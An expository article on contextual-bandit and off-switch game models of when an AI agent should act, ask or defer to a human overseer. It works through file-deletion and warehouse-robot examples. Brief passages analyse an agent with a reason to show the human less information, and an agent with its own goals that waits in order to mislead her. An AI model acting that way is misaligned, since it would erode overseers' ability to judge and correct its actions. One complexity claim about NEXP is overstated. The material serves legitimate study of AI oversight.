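# Contextual bandits as a model of who should decide, a human or an AI agent, when each knows something the other does not

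## What a contextual bandit is, and how two parties fit into one

A contextual bandit is a mathematical model of repeated decisions. In each round, a decision maker observes a situation, chooses one of several actions and receives a reward that depends on the situation and the action, but doesn't learn the rewards the other actions would have given. In a clinical trial, the classic example, a doctor sees a patient's age and disease severity, picks one of two treatments and finds out how well that one worked. Choosing a news article to show each visitor to a website is the same kind of problem, since the only feedback is whether the visitor clicks on the article shown.

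In the standard model, a single party observes, chooses and learns. Several authors have divided these jobs between a human and an AI agent, given each some information the other lacks, and asked which should choose the action. For example, a coding agent that has read a whole codebase can know about a fault its supervisor would never spot, while the supervisor knows how much an outage would cost her. It isn't obvious which of them should decide, and the bandit is about the simplest repeated model in which one can work out an answer.

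### The round, the policy and the regret

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook, gives this protocol for each round $t = 1, \dots, T$:

1. The decision maker observes a context $x_t$.
2. She chooses an action $a_t$ from a set of $K$ actions.
3. She receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1 for that action, and sees no other reward.

The restriction in step 3 is called bandit feedback. Each action $a$ has a mean reward $\mu(a \mid x)$ in each context $x$. She does not know these means at the start, and they stay the same from round to round. Any change over time therefore comes from the contexts, which she can see.

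A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action to every context. If contexts arrive as independent draws from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, the expected reward of a policy in one round is

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\mu(\pi(x) \mid x)\big].$$

A decision maker who learns as she goes will usually earn less than someone who had used the best policy from the first round. The shortfall is her regret,

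$$R_\Pi(T) = T \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \mu(\pi) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t,$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of policies with which she compares herself. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the loss per round shrinks towards zero.

In an invented example, a driver chooses between two routes every morning. Half the days are dry and half are wet, and the mean rewards are as follows.

| | Dry | Wet |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.8 | 0.3 |
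| Route B | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A driver who knows the table and can see the weather takes route A when it is dry and route B when it is wet. She earns an average of $\tfrac12 \cdot 0.8 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.6 = 0.70$ a round. A driver who cannot see the weather averages $\tfrac12 \cdot 0.8 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.3 = 0.55$ on route A and $\tfrac12 \cdot 0.5 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.6 = 0.55$ on route B, so no mix of the two averages more than 0.55. Seeing the weather therefore adds 0.15 a round, or 150 over a thousand rounds. Whether that 150 counts as regret depends on $\Pi$. The second driver's expected regret is zero if $\Pi$ contains only "always A" and "always B", but 150 if it also contains policies that react to the weather. The choice of benchmark matters more with two parties, because we must decide whose information the ideal policy may use.

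### What the bandit leaves out

In supervised learning, a classifier is trained on examples that come with their correct answers, so one can score any policy on past data, including policies that nobody has ever used. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* explains that if the decision maker saw the rewards of all $K$ actions after each round, finding the best policy for the past rounds would be an ordinary classification problem with a reward attached to each label. Under bandit feedback, the decision maker sees only the reward of the chosen action, and the other $K-1$ rewards are missing from the data. A driver who takes route A on every dry day never finds out how route B does on dry days, so she sometimes has to take a route that looks worse in order to learn about it.

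A Markov decision process differs from a bandit in another respect, because its actions affect which state comes next. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) describes it by a set of states, a reward $R(s,a)$ for each action in each state, and a probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The decision maker maximises the sum of rewards over the whole horizon, so she may accept a poor reward today to reach a better state tomorrow. A bandit has no such transitions, so taking route A today does not change tomorrow's weather.

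Deciding whether an application meets that condition takes some judgement. *OLIVIA* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats a language model's choice of its next software tool as a contextual bandit. The context is the model's internal representation of the task so far, and the reward is 1 if the task still requires the chosen tool. However, each tool call adds to the history from which the model makes its next choice, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, so later contexts depend on earlier actions. Their method still improved results on four tool-use benchmarks, so the bandit is a useful approximation there, but a theorem that assumes independent contexts does not automatically apply to such a system.

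### Origins, and an algorithm that weighs many policies at once

Herbert Robbins introduced the bandit without contexts in 1952. Goldenshluger and Zeevi (2009), in *Woodroofe's one-armed bandit problem revisited*, credit Michael Woodroofe with the first version with a context, in 1979. In Woodroofe's model, one treatment has a known reward, and the reward of the other equals a measured trait of the patient, minus an unknown threshold, plus noise. The best policy is to give the uncertain treatment to patients whose trait exceeds the threshold. Goldenshluger and Zeevi found that the growth of regret depends on how many patients are close to the threshold, where the two treatments are nearly equal and the doctor can easily pick the wrong one. If few are, total regret stays bounded however long the trial runs. In the typical case, it grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of patients,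 and if many patients are close to the threshold, it grows like a power of that number.

Computer scientists reached the problem by another road and gave it several names. Beygelzimer, Langford and colleagues (2010), in *Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Supervised Learning Guarantees*, list "associative reinforcement learning" and the bandit problem "with expert advice" among them, where an expert is simply a policy. The standard algorithm from this line of work is EXP4. It begins with equal weights on $N$ policies and repeats four steps in every round:

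1. Each policy names its action for the current context.
2. The algorithm draws an action at random, with a probability $p$ proportional to the total weight behind that action.
3. It observes the reward $r$ and records $r/p$ as the estimated reward of the drawn action, and zero for every other action.
4. It multiplies the weight of each policy by an exponential function of the estimate for the action which that policy had named.

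Dividing by $p$ makes up for the missing observations. If the algorithm draws an action with probability $p$, that action contributes $r/p$ in a fraction $p$ of cases and zero otherwise, so its average contribution is $r$.

In the route example there are four policies: always A, always B, A when dry and B when wet, and the reverse. Suppose the first day is dry and the algorithm draws route A, with probability one half, for a reward of 0.8. The estimate for A is then 1.6. Both "always A" and "A when dry, B when wet" gain weight, and the other two fall behind. A single trip has shifted the balance among all four policies, which explains why the regret depends so weakly on their number:

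$$\mathbb{E}[R_\Pi(T)] = O\big(\sqrt{K T \ln N}\big).$$

With two actions, ten thousand rounds and a million policies, the expression under the root is about 276,000 and the root about 526, or 5 per cent of the rounds (constants aside). An algorithm that treated each policy as a separate action would have a bound of order $\sqrt{NT} = 100{,}000$, which is ten times the number of rounds and so guarantees nothing. According to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, EXP4's bound is close to the best possible, but EXP4's computing time grows in proportion to $N$ rather than $\log N$.

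In the plain version of EXP4, $r/p$ is huge when $p$ is tiny, so the estimates can vary widely and the guarantee holds only on average. Beygelzimer and colleagues developed a variant, EXP4.P, whose bound holds with high probability. It keeps a minimum probability on every action and gives some extra weight to policies whose estimates are uncertain. Their paper also shows by example why sampling policies evenly fails. Suppose more than $2T$ policies recommend worthless actions and one recommends an action that always gives a reward of 1. A learner who follows a policy drawn evenly from those still in contention will, more likely than not, go through all $T$ rounds without trying the good action. A minimum probability on every action avoids this, because there are only $K$ actions to try.

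Beygelzimer and colleagues also quantify how much bandit feedback slows learning. If the learner saw the rewards of all $K$ actions, regret would be of order $\sqrt{T \ln N}$. Because it sees only the chosen action's reward, it needs about $K$ times as much experience to reach the same accuracy.

### Private information on both sides

EXP4 assumes one decision maker who sees the whole context. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, split the context between an agent and a human. In each round the agent observes $x_t$ and sends the human a recommendation $m_t = f(x_t)$, which can be a suggested action, a risk score or a highlighted image. The human observes the recommendation and her own context $z_t$, and chooses the action $a_t = g(m_t, z_t)$. Both then see the action and the reward. In their medical example,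 the algorithm has access to genome data that no doctor could survey, and the doctor knows about diseases in the patient's family and about records that nobody has digitised.

In the model of Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, both parties see the context, and the private facts are types that chance fixes once and for all before the first round. The human's type $\theta$ determines how much she values each possible outcome, $R_\theta(o)$. The agent's type $\omega$ determines how likely each outcome is if someone carries out its proposal, $O_\omega(o)$. The expected payoff of the proposal combines the two,

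$$f(\theta, \omega) = \sum_o O_\omega(o)\, R_\theta(o),$$

and neither party can calculate it alone.

If the private fact is a fresh context, it is of no use after its round, so the party that holds it has to convey it before then. If it is a type, it persists across rounds and every outcome is evidence about it, so the other party can gradually learn it without being told.

The two parties can also differ in what they know about the rewards. Bordt and von Luxburg let both see the reward. Tong gives both the same payoff but lets the agent see only the outcome, such as a dropped load, and not its value to the human, because the agent could otherwise infer her preferences from the rewards. Each party may also not know the set of rules the other is choosing from, which Bordt and von Luxburg call opacity.

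Both models assume a shared reward, so they are team problems, in which several decision makers have different information and a common payoff. *Dynamic Team Theory of Stochastic Differential Decision Systems* (2013) traces this class of problems to Marschak and Radner's work on organisations. The natural benchmark is the team optimum, the best result the parties can reach if they agree on their rules beforehand and then act on separate information. It can be lower than what a single, fully informed party would earn, because agreeing on rules does not let either party see what the other sees.

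### "Who decides" as a choice inside the model

The route example can include two parties, an agent that sees the weather and a human who sees whether roadworks have closed route A. Roadworks close it one day in five, whatever the weather, and a closed route yields nothing. The human alone still earns 0.55, because she avoids A when it is closed but has no reason to prefer either route when it is open. The agent alone earns 0.62, because it cannot see the roadworks and route A now yields an average of only $0.8 \cdot 0.8 = 0.64$ on a dry day. Someone who knew both facts would earn 0.67. The human's knowledge therefore adds nothing by itself, since taking B every day also yields 0.55, but it adds 0.05 a round when combined with the agent's.

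How much of that 0.05 the pair collects depends on how they share the decision.

| Arrangement | What the parties do | Mean reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | She chooses without the weather | 0.55 |
| Agent alone | It chooses without news of roadworks | 0.62 |
| Advise | The agent names a route; the human follows unless it is closed | 0.67 |
| Defer | The agent takes B when wet and leaves the choice to the human when dry | 0.67, if she infers that it is dry |
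| Ask | When dry, the agent proposes A and asks the human to check it, at a cost $c$ per request | $0.67 - 0.5c$ |
| Override | The agent proposes a route daily; the human replaces a closed one, at a cost $d$ each time | $0.67 - 0.1d$ |

The result of deferring depends on what the human infers from it. If she infers from the handover that the day is dry, she takes A whenever it is open. If she infers nothing, the two routes look equally good to her and she may take B. Asking and overriding also happen on different days. The agent asks on every dry day, so asking is worthwhile only if $c$ is below 0.1. The human overrides one day in ten and gains 0.5 each time, so overriding is worthwhile even if each override reduces the reward by up to 0.5. But the override row assumes that she can check every proposal without effort, which is rarely true of a busy supervisor.

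Asking and deferring are thus actions with their own payoffs, which can be compared with those of the other actions. In Bordt and von Luxburg's model, the agent can recommend one of $K$ actions or send a symbol $D$ that leaves the decision to the human. They also consider fixed rules that assign the decision based on what the human sees or on what the agent sees, so either party can determine who decides. In Tong's model, the agent chooses between playing its proposal and asking, and the human chooses between trusting and overseeing. The human can stop a proposal only if the agent has asked, and both asking and overseeing can carry a penalty.

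### Why the model is tractable, and how far

Suppose a coordinator picks the rules of both parties. Let $s$ be the current situation, $\mu$ the belief that the parties hold in common about each other's types, $a$ the pair of rules for this round, and $\gamma$ a discount on future rewards. The value of playing well from round $t$ onwards is

$$V_t(s, \mu) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s, a; \mu) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s', \mu')\big] \Big\}.$$

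In a problem with lasting states, the choice of $a$ affects the immediate reward $r$, the next state $s'$ and the next belief $\mu'$. In a contextual bandit, $s'$ is a fresh draw regardless of what the parties did, so a choice matters only for its immediate reward and the information it reveals.

If the model included physical states, taking route A in the wet could, for example, leave the van stuck for a week. Asking for advice on a wet morning might then prevent today's loss, keep the van on the road for the following days, and teach the agent something about the human while there are still trips left to correct. Each of these benefits depends on how the pair will behave later, which depends in turn on the state and their beliefs at that point. Tong leaves physical states out because the benefits are entangled in this way. Without states, one can find the best rules for a single round by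 comparing every combination of which of the agent's types ask and which of the human's types oversee. With two types on each side, there are $2^2 \cdot 2^2 = 16$ combinations, and one can derive exact thresholds that Tong expects would remain conjecture in the version with states.

Complexity theory offers some support. Bernstein and colleagues asked how hard it is to tell whether any policy reaches a given total reward over a finite horizon. For one decision maker who sees the full state, the problem is P-complete, so an algorithm can solve it in time polynomial in the size of its description. For one who sees only part of the state, it is PSPACE-complete, and the known exact algorithms take exponential time. For two or more decision makers who share a reward and each see only part of the state, they proved it complete for NEXP, the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can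 solve in exponential time. It is proven that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for NEXP-complete problems, whereas the corresponding claim about PSPACE is still a conjecture. In the worst case, solving the problem with two or more decision makers probably takes doubly exponential time.

The proof turns a known puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to decide whether a few types of square tile can fill an enormous grid, given rules about which may lie next to which. In the game, two players each learn one position on the grid, bit by bit, without seeing the other's. Each then names a tile, and both lose a point if the two tiles break a rule for those positions. The players can be certain of never losing a point only if their policies contain the same complete and correct tiling, so finding perfect policies amounts to solving the puzzle.

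Each player in this game has only one available action until the last step, so nothing they do changes the state before then. The difficulty comes entirely from long private histories that the players cannot share. So the theorem does not show that actions with lasting effects are what makes joint decisions hard, and removing those effects would not be enough to make them easy. The bandit helps because its contexts are also independent from round to round, so a party can act well on its current observation and its beliefs about lasting facts, without a policy that covers every possible history. If a single private context were as rich as a position on that grid, one round would be as hard as the game.

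Team problems can be hard to solve even at a modest scale. Computing the best value a team can reach is NP-hard in general, according to *Non-signaling Approximations of Stochastic Team Problems* (2019). The models of a human and an agent stay manageable partly because they are small. Tong gets explicit thresholds for two types on each side. Bordt and von Luxburg give each party a finite list of policies and ignore computing time. They study how many rounds two separate learners need, which can be far more than one learner with both contexts would need.

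Beliefs still carry over from one round to the next. The outcome of one round changes what the human thinks of the agent's later proposals. A request for oversight can do the same, so it may be worth making solely for what she learns from it. Tong therefore treats the common belief as a state that the parties' choices change, and leaves the optimal policy over many rounds as an open problem.

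## One decision, two private observations: the file deletion game

When there is only one round and both parties know the payoffs in advance, there is nothing to learn, and the only problem left is how the two should combine what each has seen. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies this case. It describes the game as a dynamic Bayesian game, in which players move in turn on private information, and as an assistance game, in which an AI tries to maximise a human's payoff. The paper doesn't call it a bandit, but it is also a two-party bandit with one round and mean rewards that both parties know.

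### The Off-Switch Game

Garber and colleagues start from an older model in which only the agent lacks information. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider an agent with one possible action, worth $U$ to the human. The agent can act without consulting her, for a payoff of $U$, or switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. It can also announce the action and wait for her to either allow it, for $U$, or switch the agent off, for 0. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) puts this model in standard game-theoretic form. Chance draws $U$ at the start, and the human knows its value, while the agent has only a probability distribution over it.

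A rational human allows the action if $U$ is positive and stops it if $U$ is negative. The agent's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two options, is therefore

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\big\}.$$

The first term is the agent's gain from waiting rather than switching itself off, and the second is its gain from waiting rather than acting at once. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the agent thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative. Suppose the agent believes the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once yields 7 on average and waiting yields 9, even though the agent is fairly confident the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information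 never hurts a rational decision maker, since the human's choice reveals the sign of $U$.

The result depends on her choosing well. If the human in this example stops every bad action but also blocks good ones with probability $e$, waiting yields $9(1-e)$, and the agent should act at once when $e$ exceeds 2/9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. For an agent whose belief about $U$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they prove that

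$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, P(C),$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she allows an action worth $U$, $\pi'$ is its slope, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the agent's best guess. The second term is what the agent would lose if the overruling came at random, like a lightning strike. The first grows with the agent's uncertainty and with how closely her decision tracks $U$. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds two further reasons why an agent might not defer: it might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what we actually prefer.

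So far, the human has been the better informed party. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the human and the agent may have different information about the world, but they mention only the case where the agent lacks a fact the human has. Garber and colleagues let each party see something the other cannot.

### Four ways to decide whether to run the code

In the main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only she knows which. The agent has either legacy code, which works only on 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0, and only the agent can see which it has. The four combinations of version and code are equally likely. The agent can run the code, discard it, or ask the human and wait for her answer. If the code runs, both receive the payoff in the table. If it doesn't, both receive 0.

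| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, which explains the −5, whereas legacy code on the newer system merely fails to delete the files. Four arrangements are worth comparing:

- **The agent decides alone.** Legacy code is worth $(3-1)/2 = 1$ on average, so the agent runs it. Modern code is worth $(-5+5)/2 = 0$, so it makes no difference whether the agent runs that. The value is $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = 0.5$.
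- **The human decides alone.** The agent always waits. On version 1.0 the code is worth $(3-5)/2 = -1$ on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0 it is worth $(-1+5)/2 = 2$, so she allows it. The value is 1.
- **They follow the best joint rule.** The agent runs legacy code without asking and waits if the code is modern. The human stops the code on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0. The value is $(3-1+5)/4 = 1.75$.
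- **They pool their information.** The code runs exactly when it is compatible, for a value of $(3+5)/4 = 2$.

The human behaves the same way under the best joint rule as when she decides alone. The whole gain of 0.75 comes from legacy code on version 1.0, which she would block for fear of a crash. The agent can see that the code is legacy and therefore cannot crash anything. The agent doesn't know whether the code will work, but the worst outcome is −1, so it does better to go ahead than to let her block it. With modern code the outcome is either +5 or −5 and only the human can tell which, so the agent asks her. The best rule therefore has the agent decide about legacy code and leave decisions about modern code to the human.

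The pair cannot gain the remaining 0.25 as long as the agent can only ask and not explain. To gain it, the human would have to allow legacy code on version 1.0 and stop modern code on the same version. If the agent waited in both cases, she could not tell the two requests apart and would have to give them the same answer. The pair must therefore make a mistake in at least one of the four combinations, and running legacy code on version 2.0 causes the smallest loss. If that loss were 4 instead of 1, the agent would do better to drop legacy code without asking and still ask only about modern code, for a value of 1.25.

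### What the human can infer from a wait

A human who knows the agent's rule can infer that the code is modern whenever the agent asks her. Garber and colleagues therefore describe waiting as implicit communication, which can give the human one bit of information about what the agent saw. In the file deletion game she doesn't need that information, because she would stop the code on 1.0 and allow it on 2.0 anyway.

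A smaller game from the paper's appendix illustrates this inference. Each party sees a number, 1 or 2, and the four combinations are equally likely. The action yields +2 if the numbers differ and −1 if they match. Knowing one number doesn't help predict whether the two differ, so a human who infers nothing from a request expects $(2-1)/2 = 0.5$ from the action and always allows it. The pair then earns 0.5 on average. They can do better if the agent acts without asking when it sees a 1 and asks when it sees a 2. When it asks, she knows that its number is 2, so she allows the action if hers is 1 and stops it if hers is 2. The only remaining mistake is to act when both numbers are 1, and the average payoff rises to $(2+2-1)/4 = 0.75$. The agent asks partly to tell her that its number is 2, and the plan works only if she understands the request that way.

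### When one party can leave the decision to the other

The Off-Switch Game and the file deletion game differ in whether the agent sees anything useful that the human doesn't. Garber and colleagues make this precise. Let $S$ be the full state (the version and the code type, for example), and let $O^H$ and $O^A$ be what the human and the agent observe. The agent's observation is redundant if

$$O^A \perp S \mid O^H,$$

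which means that to someone who already has the human's observation, the agent's observation gives no further information about the state. They prove that if the agent's observation is redundant, there is an optimal pair of rules in which the agent always waits. If the human's is redundant, there is one in which the agent never waits. The party in charge doesn't have to know the whole state, as long as the other has nothing to add. An agent that sees only a blurred copy of the human's screen can leave everything to her, even if the screen itself shows only part of the situation. The Off-Switch Game is the special case in which the human also knows exactly what the action is worth.

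Full communication has the same effect. If the parties can exchange free messages before the agent moves, and the agent has at least as many messages as possible observations, it can report everything it saw and then always wait. In the file deletion game, the agent raises the value from 1.75 to 2 by saying one word, "legacy" or "modern". The human could instead tell the agent which version she has and let it decide, so who decides matters little once either party can report everything it knows.

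The effect of communication is less predictable when the number of messages is limited. Extra messages never lower the best achievable payoff, because the parties can ignore them, but they can make the agent ask more or less often. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the agent has three possible observations. With no messages, it does best to ask after all three. With two messages, it can ask after two of them, say which one it saw, and act alone after the third. With three messages, it can ask every time again. The example has a small flaw, because with two messages the agent can earn exactly as much by asking after all three observations and using one message for two of them. But a slight change to the payoffs breaks the tie, so their claim that an extra message can make the agent ask less still stands.

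### Why a better informed human may have less say

Garber and colleagues show that an agent need not consult a human more as she learns more, even though a fully informed human can make every decision. They use a variant of the file deletion game with three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code. As before, the human knows the version and the agent sees the code.

| | Type A code | Type B code |
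|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

First suppose the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If it is 2, she allows the code. If it is 1, type A code is worth −0.5 on average and type B code is worth −1, so she stops it. The agent does best by always waiting. The code runs only on version 2.0, and the value is $(3+3)/6 = 1$.

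If she can see the full version number, the best joint rule has her stop the code on version 1.0 and allow it on 1.1 and 2.0. The agent runs type A code without asking and waits for her decision on type B code. The value rises to $(1-2+3+3+3)/6 = 4/3$, although she now decides only half of the cases.

To see why, we can add up the payoffs over the three versions for each type of code and each action the agent can take.

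| | Agent runs it | Agent asks a human who sees the first digit | Agent asks a human who sees the full number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A code | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Type B code | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The extra digit makes the human much better at judging type B code, because she can now separate the −5 from the +3. But the two types need opposite answers on versions 1.0 and 1.1, and she can't see which type she has. If she answers correctly for type B, she answers wrongly for type A on both versions. Under her earlier, cruder rule, she stopped type A code on both, which was better than running it on every version. Now the agent does better by not sending her type A code.

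Garber and colleagues explain this using sets of states. New information lets the pair run the code in combinations of states that they could not single out before, such as every state except the one where running it loses 5. They choose the best set available, which may require the agent to ask more or less often than before. As with extra messages, the payoff cannot fall if both follow the best joint rule.

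Giving the agent more information can also make it defer more often, so withholding information is not a reliable way to make it defer. In another example, an agent decides whether to fix all the bugs in a codebase whose owner is a novice or an expert. An agent that can tell only "few" bugs from "more than a few" asks only when there are few. If it can distinguish "few", "some" and "many", it also asks when there are some, and the value rises from 5/3 to 11/6.

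A designer could require the agent to ask every time. In the original file deletion game, this would reduce the value from 1.75 to 1. The loss is smaller in the three-version game with a fully informed human, where the value falls from 4/3 to 7/6. Garber and colleagues defend accepting such a loss because the model's payoff, which the best joint rule maximises by definition, may not capture everything the human cares about. An agent that acts without asking her, to maximise an incomplete measure of her interests, also removes her chance to object.

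### The human who does not update on being asked

So far the human has known the agent's rule and taken it into account. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores it. She infers nothing from the agent's request, and allows the action if its expected value given her own observation is positive and stops it if negative. The agent knows this and responds as well as it can. Tong's oversight game includes a similar human, whom Tong calls "myopic".

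Garber and colleagues have two practical reasons for studying a human who ignores the request. First, she reasons one step ahead, and in experiments they cite, people who could not coordinate beforehand reasoned only one or two steps ahead about other players. Second, her rule and the agent's best response to it take only polynomial time to compute, whereas solving the game as a team problem is NP-hard, even with one round.

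In both versions of the file deletion game, a human who doesn't consider why the agent is asking would act exactly as the human does under the best joint rule. So the finding that a better informed human may have less say does not depend on subtle inferences about the agent's reasons for asking. The main difference is that giving such a human more information can lower the payoff. Garber and colleagues show this with a game in which the human has a number from 1 to 3, the agent sees one of two letters, and all six combinations are equally likely.

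| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

If she can tell only whether her number is 3, she stops the action on a 3. Otherwise she expects $(1+1+2-3)/4 = 0.25$ from the action, so she allows it. The agent waits on A and switches itself off on B, which avoids the −3. The value is $(1+2)/6 = 1/2$.

If she can see the exact number, she expects $(2-3)/2 = -0.5$ on a 2 and stops the action there too. The agent can then do no better than wait on both letters, and the action goes ahead only on a 1, for a value of $(1+1)/6 = 1/3$. By stopping on a 2, she guards against a loss that the agent would have prevented. If she understood that the agent asks only when it sees A, she would allow the action on a 2 and the pair would keep its value of 1/2.

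More information for the agent is still harmless here. The human's rule doesn't respond to the agent's, so the agent can treat her as part of its environment and faces an ordinary decision problem with one decision maker. But this also means an agent that could choose what she sees would sometimes have a reason to show her less, even though its goal is the same as hers.

All these results assume that asking doesn't reduce the reward, whereas in Tong's game it can. They also assume that the human and the agent both know the payoffs and probabilities, and that they share the same reward. An agent with goals of its own might wait in order to mislead the human. Garber and colleagues leave open how often payoffs like those in their examples occur in practice.

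## One decision with costly oversight: the warehouse robot and its operator

In the file deletion game, the agent can ask the human without penalty, so it never has to weigh the human's answer against the trouble of getting it. Tong's oversight game, in a preprint of June 2026, adds a penalty for asking and another for checking. In the main example, a warehouse robot is about to pull a load off a shelf at high speed. The robot has inspected the shelf and knows whether the retrieval is hazardous. The operator can't judge shelf mechanics, but she knows how much she would lose if the stack toppled. Tong finds conditions under which a hazardous retrieval goes ahead even though the robot knows about the hazard, the operator would stop the retrieval if she knew too, and both want the same outcome.

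### The moves and the payoff

The human's type $\theta$ is again her reward function, and the agent's type $\omega$ determines how good its proposal is. Both parties know the joint probabilities $\mu(\theta, \omega)$, but each sees only its own type. The round then has three steps:

1. Both parties see the context $s$, and a fixed policy proposes an action.
2. The agent plays the proposal or asks for oversight, and the human trusts or oversees.
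3. If the agent has asked and the human oversees, she decides what happens. Otherwise the proposal goes ahead.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) introduced these four moves. In that game the human cannot override an agent that plays, so her control depends on whether it asks.

Tong's general model lets the human substitute a different action in step 3. Most of the results concern an operator without technical knowledge, who can only accept the proposal or reject it for this round. A rejected proposal is worth 0. Asking subtracts $c_{\text{ask}}$ from the shared reward, whatever the operator does next. Overseeing subtracts a further $c_{\text{ov}}$, but only if the agent has asked.

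If the proposal goes ahead, its expected payoff is $f(\theta, \omega) = \langle O_\omega, R_\theta \rangle$, the inner product of the outcome probabilities and the outcomes' values to the human.

In Tong's example, a hazardous retrieval topples a stack or drops a load nine times in ten, and a safe one never causes either. The expected payoff is −840 for a hazardous retrieval and +430 for a safe one. The other figures in this table are invented to show how such totals can arise.

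| | Toppled stack or dropped load | Failed attempt, no damage | Clean retrieval | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the operator | −1,000 | −80 | +600 | |
| Probability with a hazard | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | −840 |
| Probability without one | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | +430 |

The robot knows which row of probabilities applies but not the values, while the operator knows the values but not which row applies.

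She could also be a second type of operator, for whom the retrieval is worth at least 0 even with a hazard, perhaps because she needs the load urgently and the rest of the stack is scrap. Tong writes $\theta_1$ for the operator who minds accidents and $\theta_0$ for the one who doesn't, and $\omega_H$ and $\omega_L$ for a robot that has and hasn't found a hazard. Let $b$ be the probability that the operator minds accidents and $q$ the probability of a hazard. The operator's type is independent of the robot's. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations use $b = 0.5$, $q = 0.3$, $c_{\text{ask}} = 100$ and $c_{\text{ov}} = 0$.

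### The best joint rule

To find the team optimum, we can again let a coordinator set both parties' rules in advance. In *Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2013), the coordinator gives each party a prescription, which is a rule for turning its private information into an action. Tong's coordinator chooses which agent types ask and which human types oversee. The human knows the agent's prescription, so she can infer something about the agent's type from a request.

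With two agent types, there are only four rules for when the agent asks. The table gives only the response of the operator who minds accidents, because the operator who doesn't mind them always lets the retrieval go ahead.

| The robot asks | What a request tells her | Her best response | Average gain over never asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | | | 0 |
| Only without a hazard | The retrieval is safe | Allow it | $-0.7 \cdot 100 = -70$ |
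| Only with a hazard | The retrieval is hazardous | Stop it | $0.3\,(0.5 \cdot 840 - 100) = 96$ |
| Always | Nothing | Allow it | $-100$ |

The best rule is to ask only about hazards. Given a hazard, there is an even chance that the operator minds accidents, in which case stopping the retrieval avoids a loss of 840. The request lowers the payoff by 100 either way, so the pair gains 320 on average from asking. Hazards occur in 30 per cent of rounds. If the operator minds accidents, this rule raises the average payoff per round from 49 to $0.7 \cdot 430 - 0.3 \cdot 100 = 271$. If she doesn't, the requests don't change what happens, and they lower the average payoff by 30 a round.

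In general, the gain from asking only about hazards is

$$q\,\big[\, b\,(|f_{1H}| - c_{\text{ov}}) - c_{\text{ask}} \,\big],$$

where $f_{1H}$ is the payoff of a hazardous retrieval to the operator who minds accidents. It is positive if

$$b > b^* = \frac{c_{\text{ask}}}{|f_{1H}| - c_{\text{ov}}} = \frac{100}{840} \approx 0.12.$$

The probability of a hazard, $q$, multiplies the whole bracket, so it affects the size of the gain but not its sign. The robot makes a request only after it has found a hazard, and by then the hazard's prior probability no longer matters. If only one retrieval in a hundred were hazardous, the gain would fall to 3.2 a round, but the robot should still ask about each hazard it finds.

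Tong also proves that the agent can't do better by asking at random. Suppose the robot asks about every hazard and also about a fraction $\alpha$ of safe retrievals. If the operator who minds accidents stops whatever she is asked about, the gain is $96 - 220.5\alpha$. If she allows everything, it is $-30 - 70\alpha$. She chooses the better response for each $\alpha$, so the gain is the higher of these two straight lines. That makes it a convex function of $\alpha$, with its maximum at one end of the range, here $\alpha = 0$. The same argument works for any number of types, because the gain is always a convex function of the agent types' probabilities of asking. The coordinator therefore only has to compare rules under which each type either always asks or never does.

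### Why both parties need to know the rule

The rule needs no enforcement. As *On the NP-completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games* explains, the best joint strategy in a game with common payoffs is always a Nash equilibrium, because a party that gained by deviating alone would raise the common payoff above its maximum. The robot therefore has no reason to hide a hazard or invent one. If it goes ahead with a hazardous retrieval instead of asking, it loses 320 on average. If it asks about a safe one, it loses 100 for the request and has an even chance of losing a retrieval worth 430, which is an average loss of 315.

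However, "never ask, always trust" is also an equilibrium. The robot has no reason to ask if the operator allows everything, because a request costs 100 and changes nothing, and the operator gains nothing by being ready to oversee if the robot never asks. Mahajan and Mannan warn that rules that are best replies to each other can perform arbitrarily badly compared with the best joint rule. In the warehouse, the difference is 96 a round, and it grows with the harm an accident does.

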